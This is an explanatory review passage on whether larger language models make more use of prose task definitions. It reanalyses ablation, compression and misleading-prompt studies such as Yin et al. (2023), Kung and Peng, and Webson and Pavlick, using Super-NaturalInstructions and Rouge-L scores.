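# Model size and the use of task definitions in language models

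## Task definitions and how their use is measured

A task definition is the prose part of a prompt that describes the input, what a language model should do with it and what the output should look like. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) trained models of three sizes on tasks with such definitions. Only the largest model scored lower when they removed the finer details from the definitions, and they called its fuller use of definitions "another emergent ability". They took the term from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), which defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Other researchers have since disputed this idea.

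The claim is hard to test because a model can answer correctly without using the definition. Most prompts in this research also contain demonstrations, which are worked input-output examples, and a couple of these are often enough to reveal the task. Label names often reveal it too, since anyone who sees that the permitted answers are "cause" and "effect" can guess the question. The model may also have met the task, or one much like it, in its training text. Even random guessing can score about as well as a trained model. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, compared a trained model with a program that picked at random from the permitted answers. After training on a single instance of each training task, the model gave exactly the right answer in 43% of cases on new classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for the random program. Before that training,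 the model scored 12.78%, probably because it gave a permitted answer only 27% of the time, compared with 97% afterwards.

### The parts of a definition

The example below comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. The task is to decide whether a verb in a passage is a "negation", in a sense that the writer had to define.

| Part | Wording |
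|---|---|
| Input | "You will be given a context and a verb separated with a newline character" |
| Action | "you have to answer if the given verb is a negation or not" |
| Added detail | a verb counts as a negation when what it describes will not exist, will not take place or "has no effect" |
| Output: label list | "Yes", "No" |
| Output: label definition | "Yes" for a negation, "No" otherwise |

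A classification task has a fixed set of answers, so its output description consists of a label list (the permitted answers) and label definitions (what each answer means). A generation task has neither, and its definition might ask for a short title for a document, with the added detail that the title should convey the main idea.

Yin and colleagues sorted the text of all 876 English definitions in the collection into eight such categories, with separate ones for added details about the input and about the output. Three of them first labelled the same 150 definitions, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The categories are therefore workable, but they do not show how much a given sentence matters. In the negation task, the sentence explaining what a negation is counts as added detail, but it also helps define the label "Yes". Yin and colleagues' condensed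 version of this definition keeps the input, the action and the two labels and omits that sentence. A model given the condensed version has to work out the unusual sense of "negation" from the demonstrations or fall back on the usual one.

### The dataset

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types, contributed by 88 students and language-processing practitioners. An earlier version had 61 tasks. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Introduction* to the project, the collection is meant to measure "generalization to unseen tasks" from instructions that describe each task plainly and completely.

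Contributors wrote the definitions themselves or adapted the guidelines given to the annotators who built the original datasets. One or two other contributors then checked whether an average speaker of the language could do the task from the text alone, usually over four to six rounds of revision. For the English tasks, paid crowdworkers also pointed out typos and unclear wording. The definitions average 56.6 words, compared with 24.8 in PromptSource and 8.2 in FLAN, two other instruction collections of the time. This length makes the dataset useful here because an eight-word instruction has few parts to remove.

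The English portion that Yin and colleagues used has 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks. The test tasks belong to 12 categories that Wang and colleagues set aside, including textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), word analogies and grammar correction. They also removed any training task drawn from the same source dataset as a test task. There is no official validation set, so Yin and colleagues held back 76 of the training tasks and used them to measure the effect of removing parts of definitions.

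An "unseen" test task is one that the split kept out of the model's instruction training. It may still have appeared in the model's earlier training data. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about InstructGPT, an OpenAI model they used for comparison. Its training data are not public, so nobody outside the company could check them for overlap with the test tasks.

### Training and scoring

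A language model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, in millions (M) or billions (B). In most of the experiments that follow, training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, each with inputs and correct outputs. The aim is for the model to do a new task from its instructions alone.

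The second stage makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues started from T5, a family of Google models in several sizes. On the 119 test tasks, a T5 model with 11B parameters scored 30.2 out of 100 without instruction tuning, and their instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 62.0. GPT-3, with 175B parameters and no instruction tuning, scored 45.0. Kung and Peng distinguish two kinds of instruction-tuned models and warn that they behave very differently. Some, like Wang and colleagues' model, are tuned to carry over to new tasks. Others, such as InstructGPT, are tuned on users' varied requests, with no clear boundary between tasks.

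The scores just given are in Rouge-L, a measure of overlap that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed for grading summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference answer of m words and a model's answer of n words,

recall R = LCS / m

precision P = LCS / n

Rouge-L = 2RP / (R + P)

when recall and precision count equally. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. In Lin's example the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three words in order with it and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares two and scores 0.5, although it reverses who did what to whom.

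Wang and colleagues chose Rouge-L because they needed a single measure for both classification and free text. It correlated closely with accuracy across types of classification task (0.970) and with human judgments across several models (0.998). It is less dependable on single tasks. When the task is to correct or rewrite a sentence, a model can score well by copying its input. Labels of more than one word also distort scores. One task asks which of two texts is simpler, and the permitted answers are "Text one" and "Text two". The wrong answer shares one of its two words with the right one, so it scores 50, and blind guessing averages 75. Kung and Peng found that models trained with full definitions gave more partly correct answers in some tasks, which slightly raised their Rouge-L on classification although their rate of exact answers barely differed.

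### Three measurements

Researchers have used at least three quantities as evidence that a model uses task definitions. They answer different questions.

The **definition benefit** is the score with the definition minus the score without it. For a model of size N,

B(N) = score with definition(N) − score without definition(N).

Everything else in the prompt has to stay the same, and the number of demonstrations matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained 3B models on prompts of various layouts and tested each on the layout it had learned. Their Rouge-L scores give the following benefits:

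| Demonstrations | Without definition | With definition | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 | 45.0 | 23.8 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 52.4 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 49.8 | 53.5 | 3.7 |

When the prompt had neither demonstrations nor a definition, it still contained a short string naming the source dataset and the task category. The definitions and the model size are the same in every row. Adding two demonstrations removes almost four fifths of the definition's benefit, because they convey much of the same information. Yin and colleagues used two demonstrations throughout, so they measured what a definition adds to a prompt that already demonstrates the task.

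A claim about model size needs a further subtraction. The size interaction is

B(large) − B(small),

and it takes four scores to compute. With invented numbers:

| | Without definition | With definition | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Large model | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The size interaction is 10 − 4 = 6 points. Given the definition, the large model leads by 16 points, but 10 of those are there without any definition and don't measure its use. A positive interaction is a weaker condition than emergence. Wei and colleagues extend the term "emergent" to techniques that bring no gain, or do harm, until the model is large enough. For a task definition to qualify, B(small) would have to be zero or negative and B(large) positive. In the toy example the small model already gains 4 points, so the benefit grows with size but is not emergent.

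An **ablation** removes one part of the definition and records the loss:

loss from part k = score with full definition − score with part k removed.

Deleting a part shows what it contributes given everything that remains, which can be much less than what it conveys. If two demonstrations in the negation task have the answers "Yes" and "No", deleting the label list may not reduce performance, and deleting the demonstrations instead may reduce it only slightly as far as the labels are concerned. Without either, the model has to guess what form the answer takes. The losses from deleting each part separately therefore need not add up to the definition benefit.

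The timing of the deletion also matters. Yin and colleagues retrained the model for every ablation, which tests whether a model can learn to do without the deleted part. Deleting text only at test time measures how much a trained model depends on it. Wang and colleagues' figures allow a comparison for whole definitions. A 3B model trained with the definition and two demonstrations fell from 54.3 to 49.0 when the definition was withheld at test time, almost the same as the 49.3 scored by a model that had never had definitions. The gap was larger with no demonstrations, where the model that lost its definitions scored 17.3 and the one trained without them scored 21.2.

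**Definition adherence** is measured under conflict. The experimenter writes a definition that contradicts what the model learned in training, for instance by stating that "Yes" marks a verb that is *not* a negation, and counts how often the answers follow the text:

adherence = answers that follow the supplied definition / all conflict cases.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tests whether models use supplied word meanings in translation when those meanings conflict with the usual ones. The models did so in 75.07% of cases. Changing "means" to "may mean" in the prompt lowered the rate to 57.34%. How often a model follows a definition therefore depends on how firmly the definition is worded, as well as on the model.

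Scores in such tests depend on the answer key. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions of the three labels in an entailment task in every possible way. They scored the answers with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and 0.74 on average with the swapped ones. They interpret such drops as a sign that models rely on definitions, which makes sense if the answers were scored against the usual labels. But with that scoring, a model that followed every swap would average below zero, and a score of 0.74 would mean that GPT-4 mostly kept using the labels in their usual sense. A drop in score shows that the swapped definitions had some effect, but calculating the adherence rate requires counting the answers that match the supplied definitions.

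### Why the measurements can disagree

A model can do well on ordinary tasks with definitions in the prompt and still ignore the definitions when they conflict with what it has learned. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026) tuned models that take both speech and text to classify recordings by intent or emotion. After ordinary instruction tuning, one 8B model scored 0.772 on new tasks with the usual label names (on macro-F1, a 0-to-1 score that weights all classes equally). When definitions contradicted the label names, instruction tuning preserved only 21% of performance. Agrawal and Ganapathy also trained the model on arbitrary symbols whose meanings changed from one training example to the next, so it could learn what a symbol stood for only from the definition. That version scored about the same with ordinary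 labels, 0.766, but the method preserved 68% of performance when definitions contradicted the label names.

A model can also follow definitions closely but benefit little from them. Suppose a model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" with 95% accuracy without a definition and 96% with one, a benefit of one percentage point. If the experimenter then swaps the meanings of the two labels in the definition and the model follows the swap nine times in ten, its adherence is high. The benefit is small only because the original definition added little to what the model could already do.

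This complicates comparisons across model sizes. A larger model has often learned more tasks and label meanings in pretraining, which raises its score *without* the definition and leaves less room for the definition to improve it. B(N) can therefore shrink as models grow, even while adherence rises. B(N) can also grow for reasons that have little to do with following a stated meaning, such as the larger model being better at finding the list of permitted answers in a long paragraph.

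## The 2023 ablation study that made the claim

Yin and colleagues presented their study in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto. They wanted to find out which parts of a task definition help a model with a new task, and whether prose is a good way to supply them. Model size was a side issue, but they tested three models, and the remark about emergence comes from comparing them.

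### Design

The eight categories are the main description of the input, added detail about the input, the action, mentions of the input within the action, the main description of the output, added detail about the output, the label list and the label definitions. The annotators mostly labelled whole sentences. They settled on the categories after a trial on 50 definitions. Agreement was lowest for the main description of the output (0.83) and for label definitions (0.84). Both values are high, but they mean that the category boundaries are least certain in the part of the definition that later turned out to matter most.

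For each ablation, Yin and colleagues retrained the model with three random seeds, tested it on the 76 held-out tasks with the same text deleted, and averaged the scores. The models were BART-Large (about 400M parameters), T5-Large (770M) and T5-XL (3B). BART belongs to a different model family, so the two T5 models are the only pair that differs mainly in size.

Each held-out task had 100 test examples. The overall averages are consistent with a split of 32 classification and 44 generation tasks. Of the 32 classification tasks, 28 are text categorization, such as giving a review one to five stars, so the classification results mostly reflect that one kind of task.

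For comparison, they also tested:

- prompts with the usual two demonstrations and no definition;
- definitions with their words in shuffled order;
- a metadata template, which replaces the prose with the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and label list (or "generate free text" for generation tasks);
- a simple program that picks a random label in classification tasks and copies the input in generation tasks.

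The program scored 39.22. The models' Rouge-L scores on all 76 tasks include the following:

| Definition given | Text kept | BART-Large | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 40.17 | 47.55 | 53.63 |
| None | 0% | 38.63 | 43.56 | 44.26 |
| Full, words shuffled | 100% | 39.73 | 45.25 | 48.57 |
| Metadata template | n/a | 40.48 | 46.79 | 53.21 |
| Without added detail | 56% | 39.81 | 48.04 | 52.16 |
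| Without input description | 67% | 39.75 | 50.01 | 51.61 |
| Without label information | 80% | 36.99 | 43.58 | 43.85 |

### The result behind the word "emergent"

The remark about emergence concerns added detail, which makes up 44% of the text. Deleting all of it changed scores by −0.36 points for BART-Large, +0.49 for T5-Large and −1.47 for T5-XL. Yin and colleagues describe this as no degradation for the two smaller models and a two-point drop for the largest. They conclude that "larger LMs can leverage the task definitions more comprehensively".

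This is weak evidence. Deleting only the detail about the input lowered T5-XL's score by 1.67 points, and deleting only the detail about the output lowered it by 2.34. Deleting both lowered it by less than either deletion alone. If the model needed both kinds of detail, deleting both should have lowered the score by at least 2.34 points. However, each score comes from newly trained models, so differences of about a point may be noise.

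The effect doesn't change steadily with size across the three models either. T5-Large improved by 1.03 points without the input detail and by 0.83 without the output detail, while the smaller BART-Large got slightly worse each time.

Deleting all added detail lowered T5-XL's score by 4.12 points on classification tasks and 0.57 points on generation tasks. This may be because some of the detail explains what the labels mean, as the sentence about negation does in the earlier example. However, T5-Large gained 1.81 points on the same classification tasks without the detail.

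Deleting all description of the input lowered T5-XL's score by 2.02 points overall and by 5.88 on classification tasks, while deleting the added detail lowered its overall score by 1.47. Yin and colleagues nevertheless say that removing input descriptions has "nearly no negative impact", although they note elsewhere that larger models tend to make more use of these descriptions. If a loss of 2.02 points is negligible, it is hard to treat a loss of 1.47 as the sign of a new ability.

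### The benefit of the whole definition

A much larger effect appears in the same results when the full definition is compared with none. Yin and colleagues don't stress it, but subtracting their scores gives the definition benefit for each model:

| Benefit in Rouge-L points | BART-Large | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1.5 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Classification | 3.2 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Generation | 0.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

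The benefit more than doubles at each step, on both kinds of task. The full definition helps T5-XL 5.4 points more than it helps T5-Large. T5-XL has about four times as many parameters, but it leads T5-Large by only 0.7 points without a definition, compared with 6.1 points with the full one. Nearly all of the larger model's advantage in this experiment therefore depends on the definition. Two demonstrations alone helped both models about equally.

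This is better support for a link between model size and the use of definitions than the result Yin and colleagues highlighted. It doesn't fit the definition of emergence they cite, because the smaller models already benefit. Whether the growth is sudden is a separate question. On classification tasks, BART-Large scored 48.92 with full definitions, below the 53.36 for random labels, so its small benefit from definitions may partly reflect its poor performance on the tasks.

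Shuffling the words in a definition keeps the label names and the topic but destroys the grammar, which gives a rough idea of how much the models read the definitions as sentences. Compared with no definition, shuffled definitions raised the scores by 1.1, 1.7 and 4.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Putting the words in the correct order added another 0.4, 2.3 and 5.1 points. T5-XL thus got almost half of its benefit from shuffled words, but it also gained more than the smaller models from the correct order.

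Later work on noisy instructions gives a mixed picture of how much word order matters in training. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned models on instructions damaged in six ways, including shuffling or deleting a quarter of the words. An 8B Llama model scored 66.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after training only on damaged instructions, and 65.8 after training on intact ones. But an MMLU instruction has to convey little more than that the model should pick an answer, while the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions often depend on details that only the definition supplies.

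The size of the benefit also depends on the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues found a benefit of 5.0 points for a 3B T5 model with two demonstrations, a little over half of the 9.4 here. The training recipe was the same, and the full-definition scores on the official test tasks were almost the same (54.3 for Wang and colleagues, 54.08 for Yin and colleagues). The most likely reason for the gap is that the 76 held-out tasks contain so much text categorization, where a list of the permitted categories is very useful. Wang and colleagues made this comparison only at 3B, and Yin and colleagues made it only on the held-out tasks, so it is unknown how the benefit changes with model size on the official test tasks.

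*Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger models on ten tasks from the same collection. It compared ten models of 1.5B to 70B parameters without training them further, giving each four demonstrations with or without the task definition. Adding the definition raised the average score by 2.3 points for GPT2-xl, the smallest model, and by 6.8 for Llama-2-70B. The gain did not increase steadily with size. Vicuna-33B gained only 1.2 points, less than any smaller model. Within the OPT family, the gain was 2.6 points at 30B and between 4 and 5 at 66B, depending on which of two reported scores is used. These results broadly agree with the 2023 study. They also show that a 1.5B model can benefit from a definition without any instruction tuning.

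The benefit can instead shrink with model size when the prompt contains a procedure that larger models already know. *PRIME* (2026) tests models of 8B, 30B and 120B parameters on algorithmic tasks. Its optimized prompts combine worked examples, a list of constraints, a procedure for checking the work and a description of the answer format. Removing all four lowered accuracy by 59.5 points at 8B, 49.1 at 30B and 38.6 at 120B. Removing only the list of constraints, the component most like a task definition, lowered accuracy by 18.4, 9.1 and 4.6 points. *PRIME* attributes this pattern to larger models having already learned such constraints in pretraining. The largest model also scored 96.4% with the full prompt, which leaves little room for a prompt component to help. So the benefit does not always grow with model size, even if it does on the tasks that Yin and colleagues used.

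### Labels account for most of the benefit

The metadata template complicates the idea that larger models understand prose definitions better. It has no sentences describing the task, yet it scored within a point of the full definition for all three models. On classification tasks, T5-XL scored 73.43 with the template and 70.82 with the prose. On generation tasks, where the template has no labels, the prose scored 1.9 points higher.

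The template's benefit over no definition also grows with size, from 1.9 points for BART-Large to 3.2 for T5-Large and 9.0 for T5-XL. Full definitions give similar gains. The growth could therefore come largely from larger models making better use of a list of permitted answers and a few words about the type of task, rather than from reading prose more closely.

Deleting label information supports the same conclusion. When Yin and colleagues removed the label lists and label definitions, 80% of the text remained, including the descriptions of the input and the action. Both T5 models then scored within half a point of their results with no definition, and BART-Large scored 1.6 points below its no-definition result.

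Generation tasks have no labels, so the deletion left their definitions unchanged, but T5-XL's score on them still fell from 41.17 to 35.53, slightly below its score without definitions. Because these tasks make up more than half of the set, they account for about a third of the model's overall loss. Yin and colleagues list this among the results they cannot easily explain. Definitions without labels may give a model so little useful information during training that it learns to ignore definitions in general. If so, the ablation measures a change in what the model learned as well as the value of the missing text.

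They also removed the two kinds of label information separately and split the classification tasks by whether the same set of labels had appeared in training. The changes in score were:

| Labels | Without label list | Without label definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | +0.12 | −13.21 |
| New | −15.85 | −6.09 |

They don't name the model behind these figures, but only T5-XL's average losses are large enough to match. The pattern makes sense, because a model that was never trained to answer "stereotype" or "anti-stereotype" needs the list of allowed labels. A model that was often trained to answer "Yes" or "No" can do without the list, but it still needs information about what "Yes" means in the task at hand, since the word has stood for many different things in training.

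The label definitions also provide the study's clearest sign that the larger model uses stated meanings more. On classification tasks, removing them lowered BART-Large's score by 1.9 points, T5-Large's by 2.8 and T5-XL's by 9.5. But T5-XL did very well with the metadata template, which has no label definitions either, and that is difficult to reconcile with the model needing them. Sentences that define labels usually name them too, so deleting such a sentence may also have removed the only mention of a permitted answer, while the template always keeps the complete list.

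### Compressing definitions automatically

The categories reflect what human readers thought the sentences were for. To find out, without using those categories, what the models relied on, Yin and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Syntax-guided Task Definition Compression, which shortens a definition for a particular model. It needs only the model's answers, not access to its parameters.

The idea comes from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, who repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Yin and colleagues tried a word-by-word version, but it was either less efficient or produced slightly worse definitions. Their own method deletes whole phrases first, so that more of the remaining text is readable:

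1. Train the model on tasks with full definitions, then leave its parameters unchanged.
2. Take a held-out task and measure the model's score on 100 examples with the full definition.
3. Use a parser to divide the definition into a tree, with sentences and clauses at the top, shorter phrases below them and single words at the bottom.
4. Starting at the top, delete one branch with everything under it and measure the score again on the same 100 examples.
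5. If the score is at least as high as with the full definition, leave the branch out. Otherwise put it back.
6. Go through the rest of that layer, then the layers below it, until every remaining word has had its turn.
7. Test the shortened definition on 100 other examples of the task.

The last step matters because the algorithm tries many deletions and keeps those that work on the first set of examples, some of which could work by luck.

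The scores on the second set of examples were:

| Model | Tokens removed | Full definition | Compressed definition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 48% | 40.7 | 41.9 | 1.2 |
| T5-Large | 66% | 47.7 | 49.3 | 1.6 |
| T5-XL | 59% | 50.3 | 53.1 | 2.8 |

If larger models used definitions more fully, the algorithm should remove fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) from theirs. There is no such trend, as the algorithm removed more for T5-XL than for BART-Large but less than for T5-Large. The gain from compression does increase with size, but T5-XL started from an oddly low score. With full definitions it scored 50.3 here, compared with 53.63 in the ablation experiments, while the other two models' scores barely differ between the experiments. Compression therefore brought T5-XL back to roughly its earlier level. The examples may differ, but Yin and colleagues don't explain why only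 one model's score changed so much.

The compression results broadly match the ablations. The algorithm kept 80% of the label definitions and 66% of the main output descriptions, but only about a third of the main input descriptions. It kept about half of the text describing the action and sometimes deleted the main verb, so that the definition no longer stated what to do. In some tasks it kept only part of the label list. Yin and colleagues infer that the model can work out the missing labels from the few that remain. The demonstrations probably help, since they show the form of the answers.

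The algorithm removed much more from the definitions of generation tasks than from those of classification tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest either that classification needs longer definitions or that the models don't interpret definitions of generation tasks accurately. Definitions helped only slightly on generation tasks, which is compatible with both explanations.

If a model performs just as well after words are deleted from its input, that is only weak evidence about what it understands. Feng and colleagues could often cut a sentence to one or two words without lowering the model's confidence in its answer, although people did worse with the same shortened sentences. They attributed this to the models' overconfidence and their sensitivity to small changes in the input. Many compressed task definitions were also incomplete and unnatural. They may still produce good results because a few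 familiar words are enough to trigger the right kind of answer, rather than because the model follows a description.

Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, used three methods to shorten a different set of 60 open-ended prompts while trying to keep the model's output similar. One method was an evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates and has the model shorten them further. It cut prompts to 4% of their original length for Llama 3.1 8B and to 19% for Qwen2.5 32B, and the outputs stayed about equally similar to the originals for both models. This could mean that larger models use more of a prompt, but the two models come from different families and each rewrote its own prompts, so the 8B model may simply have shortened them more aggressively. The similarity score also does not show that the answers were correct.

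### Definitions as triplets

Yin and colleagues suspected that some of the difficulty came from how the definitions were written. Many contributors had worked on the collection, each in a different style, which could make the key information hard to find. They therefore reduced every definition to a template with three entries, for the input, the action and the output. They used a parser to extract the main phrases and corrected its mistakes by hand. For classification tasks, the output entry contains the labels and any label definitions. The condensed negation definition described earlier is one of these triplets.

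They also added a training stage called meta-tuning before instruction tuning. The model receives two demonstrations of a task and a tag for one of the three entries, and it has to write that entry. For example, if it receives two answers and the tag for the output, it must state the permitted answers. Each training task provides three such exercises. The model sees the same demonstrations later, so the extra stage doesn't give it additional examples of the tasks.

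For this experiment Yin and colleagues used the 119 official test tasks:

| Model | Full definition | Triplet | Triplet and meta-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 40.70 | 43.76 | 44.89 |
| T5-Large | 47.50 | 50.84 | 51.46 |
| T5-XL | 54.08 | 55.58 | 56.12 |

The triplets raised the scores by 3.1, 3.3 and 1.5 points. Meta-tuning added another 1.1, 0.6 and 0.5, though some of that gain may come from the training settings, because the researchers searched for new ones after adding meta-tuning. With both changes, the 770M T5 model came within a point of the 175B InstructGPT, which scored 52.1.

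Yin and colleagues suggest that T5-XL gained least from the triplets because larger models extract key information from unstructured text better. This would support the link between size and the use of definitions. But the triplets change the content as well as the format, since they leave out most of the added detail. In the ablations, deleting that detail lowered T5-XL's score by 1.5 points and BART-Large's by 0.4, and raised T5-Large's by 0.5. Subtracting these effects from the gains leaves about 3.4 points for BART-Large, 2.9 for T5-Large and 3.0 for T5-XL. The calculation is rough because the two experiments used different tasks, but it suggests that the new format may have helped all three models about equally and that T5-XL gained less because it also lost details it had been using.

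The advantage of a fixed format may also be specific to these models, which had been trained on it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compares prose, tables, markdown and plain structured text in very long prompts for current models. The ranking of the formats varies between models, and within the same model it changes with prompt length. Prose is sometimes the best format, although it was last in both predictions registered before the experiment.

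### Limitations named in the study

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their largest model had only 3B parameters and recommend extending the analysis to larger ones, since behaviour varied with size. All the definitions were in English, so the conclusions may not carry over to other languages. They made the triplets from existing definitions, so they could not say whether triplets written from scratch would give the same improvement.

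They also restricted their conclusions mainly to conventional language-processing tasks, especially classification. Unlike a classification task, a request for the steps to book a flight has no label list, and its answer can take many forms. More powerful instruction-tuned models had appeared since they first wrote the paper, and they expected some of their conclusions might change for such models.

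## Instructions stripped of meaning or made misleading

Yin and colleagues deleted parts of task definitions and measured how much performance dropped. Other researchers have made more drastic changes, reducing the definition to a list of labels or replacing the instruction with one for a different task. A model that scores just as well after such a change may still have used the original instruction.

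### Training on labels alone

Kung and Peng trained 770M-parameter T5 models on the same dataset under three conditions. The Original condition used the contributors' own definitions. The Simplified condition kept only the permitted answers. For example, one task asks which of two sentences makes a short story implausible, and its Simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." Generation tasks have no labels, so their Simplified definitions were blank. In the Empty condition, no task had a definition. Each model was tested in the same condition it was trained in, with two demonstrations both times.

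The models trained on Simplified definitions scored almost as well as those trained on Original ones, on both classification and generation tasks and with anywhere from 10 to 800 training examples per task. The same was true of T0, another instruction-tuned model, on its own training collection, where a 3B version scored 60.69 with Simplified prompts and 61.93 with the originals. Kung and Peng conclude that definitions help only by showing which answers are possible. Their result fits Yin and colleagues' finding that a template with labels and a few keywords worked about as well as prose.

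One task in the dataset is an exception. The task is to identify what a number in a sentence refers to, such as a year, a person's age or something mentioned elsewhere in the text. The last of these has the label "REFERENCE", which is correct in 94% of the test examples. The model trained on Original definitions chose it 55% of the time, and the model trained on Simplified ones only 4% of the time. Kung and Peng suspect that the first model was influenced by the word "reference" appearing eight times in the definition. But the definition also says to prefer that answer whenever more than one is possible, so the model may just have been following the instruction.

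Learning the answer format explains much of the gain from instruction tuning, since random guessing did about as well as a lightly tuned model. With 200 examples per training task, the tuned model reached 52%, about nine points above random guessing, so with more data it learned more than the format. Failure to follow the format can also distort comparisons between models. T0 scored 34.0% on the classification tasks, below random guessing, because only 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its answers to permitted labels, it scored 51.3%, higher than their own tuned model's 47.1%.

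Kung and Peng also tested wrong demonstrations, which have the right form but an incorrect output. With up to 50 training examples per task, models trained on these scored almost the same as models trained on correct demonstrations. Yet when they put wrong demonstrations in the *test* prompts, all the models did worse, including the one trained on wrong demonstrations. The largest losses were on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". So a model can learn about as well from incorrect demonstrations as from correct ones and still rely on the content of the demonstrations in its prompt when it answers.

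### Two models with 7B parameters

Kung and Peng later repeated the definition experiment on LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta, and Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA that researchers at Stanford had tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Classification scores are percentages of exactly correct answers, and generation scores are Rouge-L:

| Model | When the definition changed | Classification, Original → Simplified | Generation, Original → Simplified |
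|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Training and test | 59.2 → 56.6 | 48.8 → 45.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | Training and test | 59.3 → 56.2 | 48.7 → 45.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | Test only | 45.1 → 41.7 | 44.4 → 34.8 |

The 7B models lost about three points after training on Simplified definitions, while the 770M model lost almost nothing. This could be because larger models use more of the definition, but the 7B models also had one demonstration in each prompt instead of the 770M model's two. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the definition added 3.5 points more with one demonstration than with two, so the missing demonstration could account for much of the difference. LLaMA also differs from T5 in design and training text, and Kung and Peng did not test a smaller LLaMA model.

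Alpaca's loss of 9.6 points on generation tasks is the largest in the table, but it can't be due to size alone, because the same model lost only 3.0 points when it was trained on the new prompts. Most of the loss therefore came from removing text that Alpaca had learned to expect. Its earlier tuning probably contributed, since the instruction in its tuning data is often the only indication of what to do. Alpaca lost 3.4 points on classification tasks, but the prompts for those tasks still contained the labels, while the generation prompts no longer had any of the definition.

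Kung and Peng acknowledge that they tested no models above 7B parameters and might have missed abilities that emerge only in larger models. They also found that training settings can make up for a large difference in size. With a higher learning rate, larger batches and more examples, their 770M model scored 52.8 on the official test tasks. Wang and colleagues' models had scored 48 at the same size and 54 at 3B.

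### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

An earlier experiment covered a much wider range of sizes. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested models from 235M to 175B parameters on textual entailment. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories and did not revise them after seeing the results:

- **Instructive** templates describe the task, for example by asking "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence, given the first.
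- **Moderately misleading** templates ask for something related, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first.
- **Extremely misleading** templates ask for something unrelated, such as whether the text is sports news.
- **Irrelevant** templates put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as advice on boiling bonito flakes.
- **Null** templates contain the two sentences and nothing else.

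Except in the tests without examples, the models also had a small number of labelled examples. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175B model, read them in its prompt, while the other models trained on them. The correct answers were always those for entailment, whatever the template asked. The table shows whether each model did significantly better with instructive templates than with each of the other kinds:

| Model | Examples | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
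|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT 235M | 4–256 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| T5 770M | 4–256 | No | No | No | No |
| T5 3B | 4–256 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| T5 11B | 16 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-3 175B | 16 | No | No | No | Yes |
| T0 3B | 4–256 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| T0 11B | 16 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| T0++ 11B | 16 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| T0 3B | 0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| T0 11B | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
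| T0++ 11B | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With labelled examples, no model of any size did significantly better with real instructions than with irrelevant remarks. Webson and Pavlick point to GPT-3, which distinguished instructive templates only from null ones, as a sign that "mere scaling does not address this issue". But within the T5 family, the number of significant differences rises with size, from none at 770M to two at 3B and three at 11B. GPT-3 isn't directly comparable with these models because it used its examples differently. The count is also a crude measure, since a model that learns the task poorly can't show much difference.

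The results without examples are more informative, but only for the T0 models, because all the others scored barely above chance. T0 distinguished one kind of template at 3B and three at 11B. T0++, which also has 11B parameters but was trained on more datasets, distinguished all four. Both size and training seem to matter. But even T0++ did suspiciously well with bad instructions. It scored 78% on entailment when asked whether the second sentence was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the question as written would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

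Here too, the answer words mattered more than the template. The models learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper instruction answered with "cat" or "dog". In this case, however, the templates did not explain what "cat" and "dog" meant, so the models had to learn it from examples.

### Unnecessary or unused

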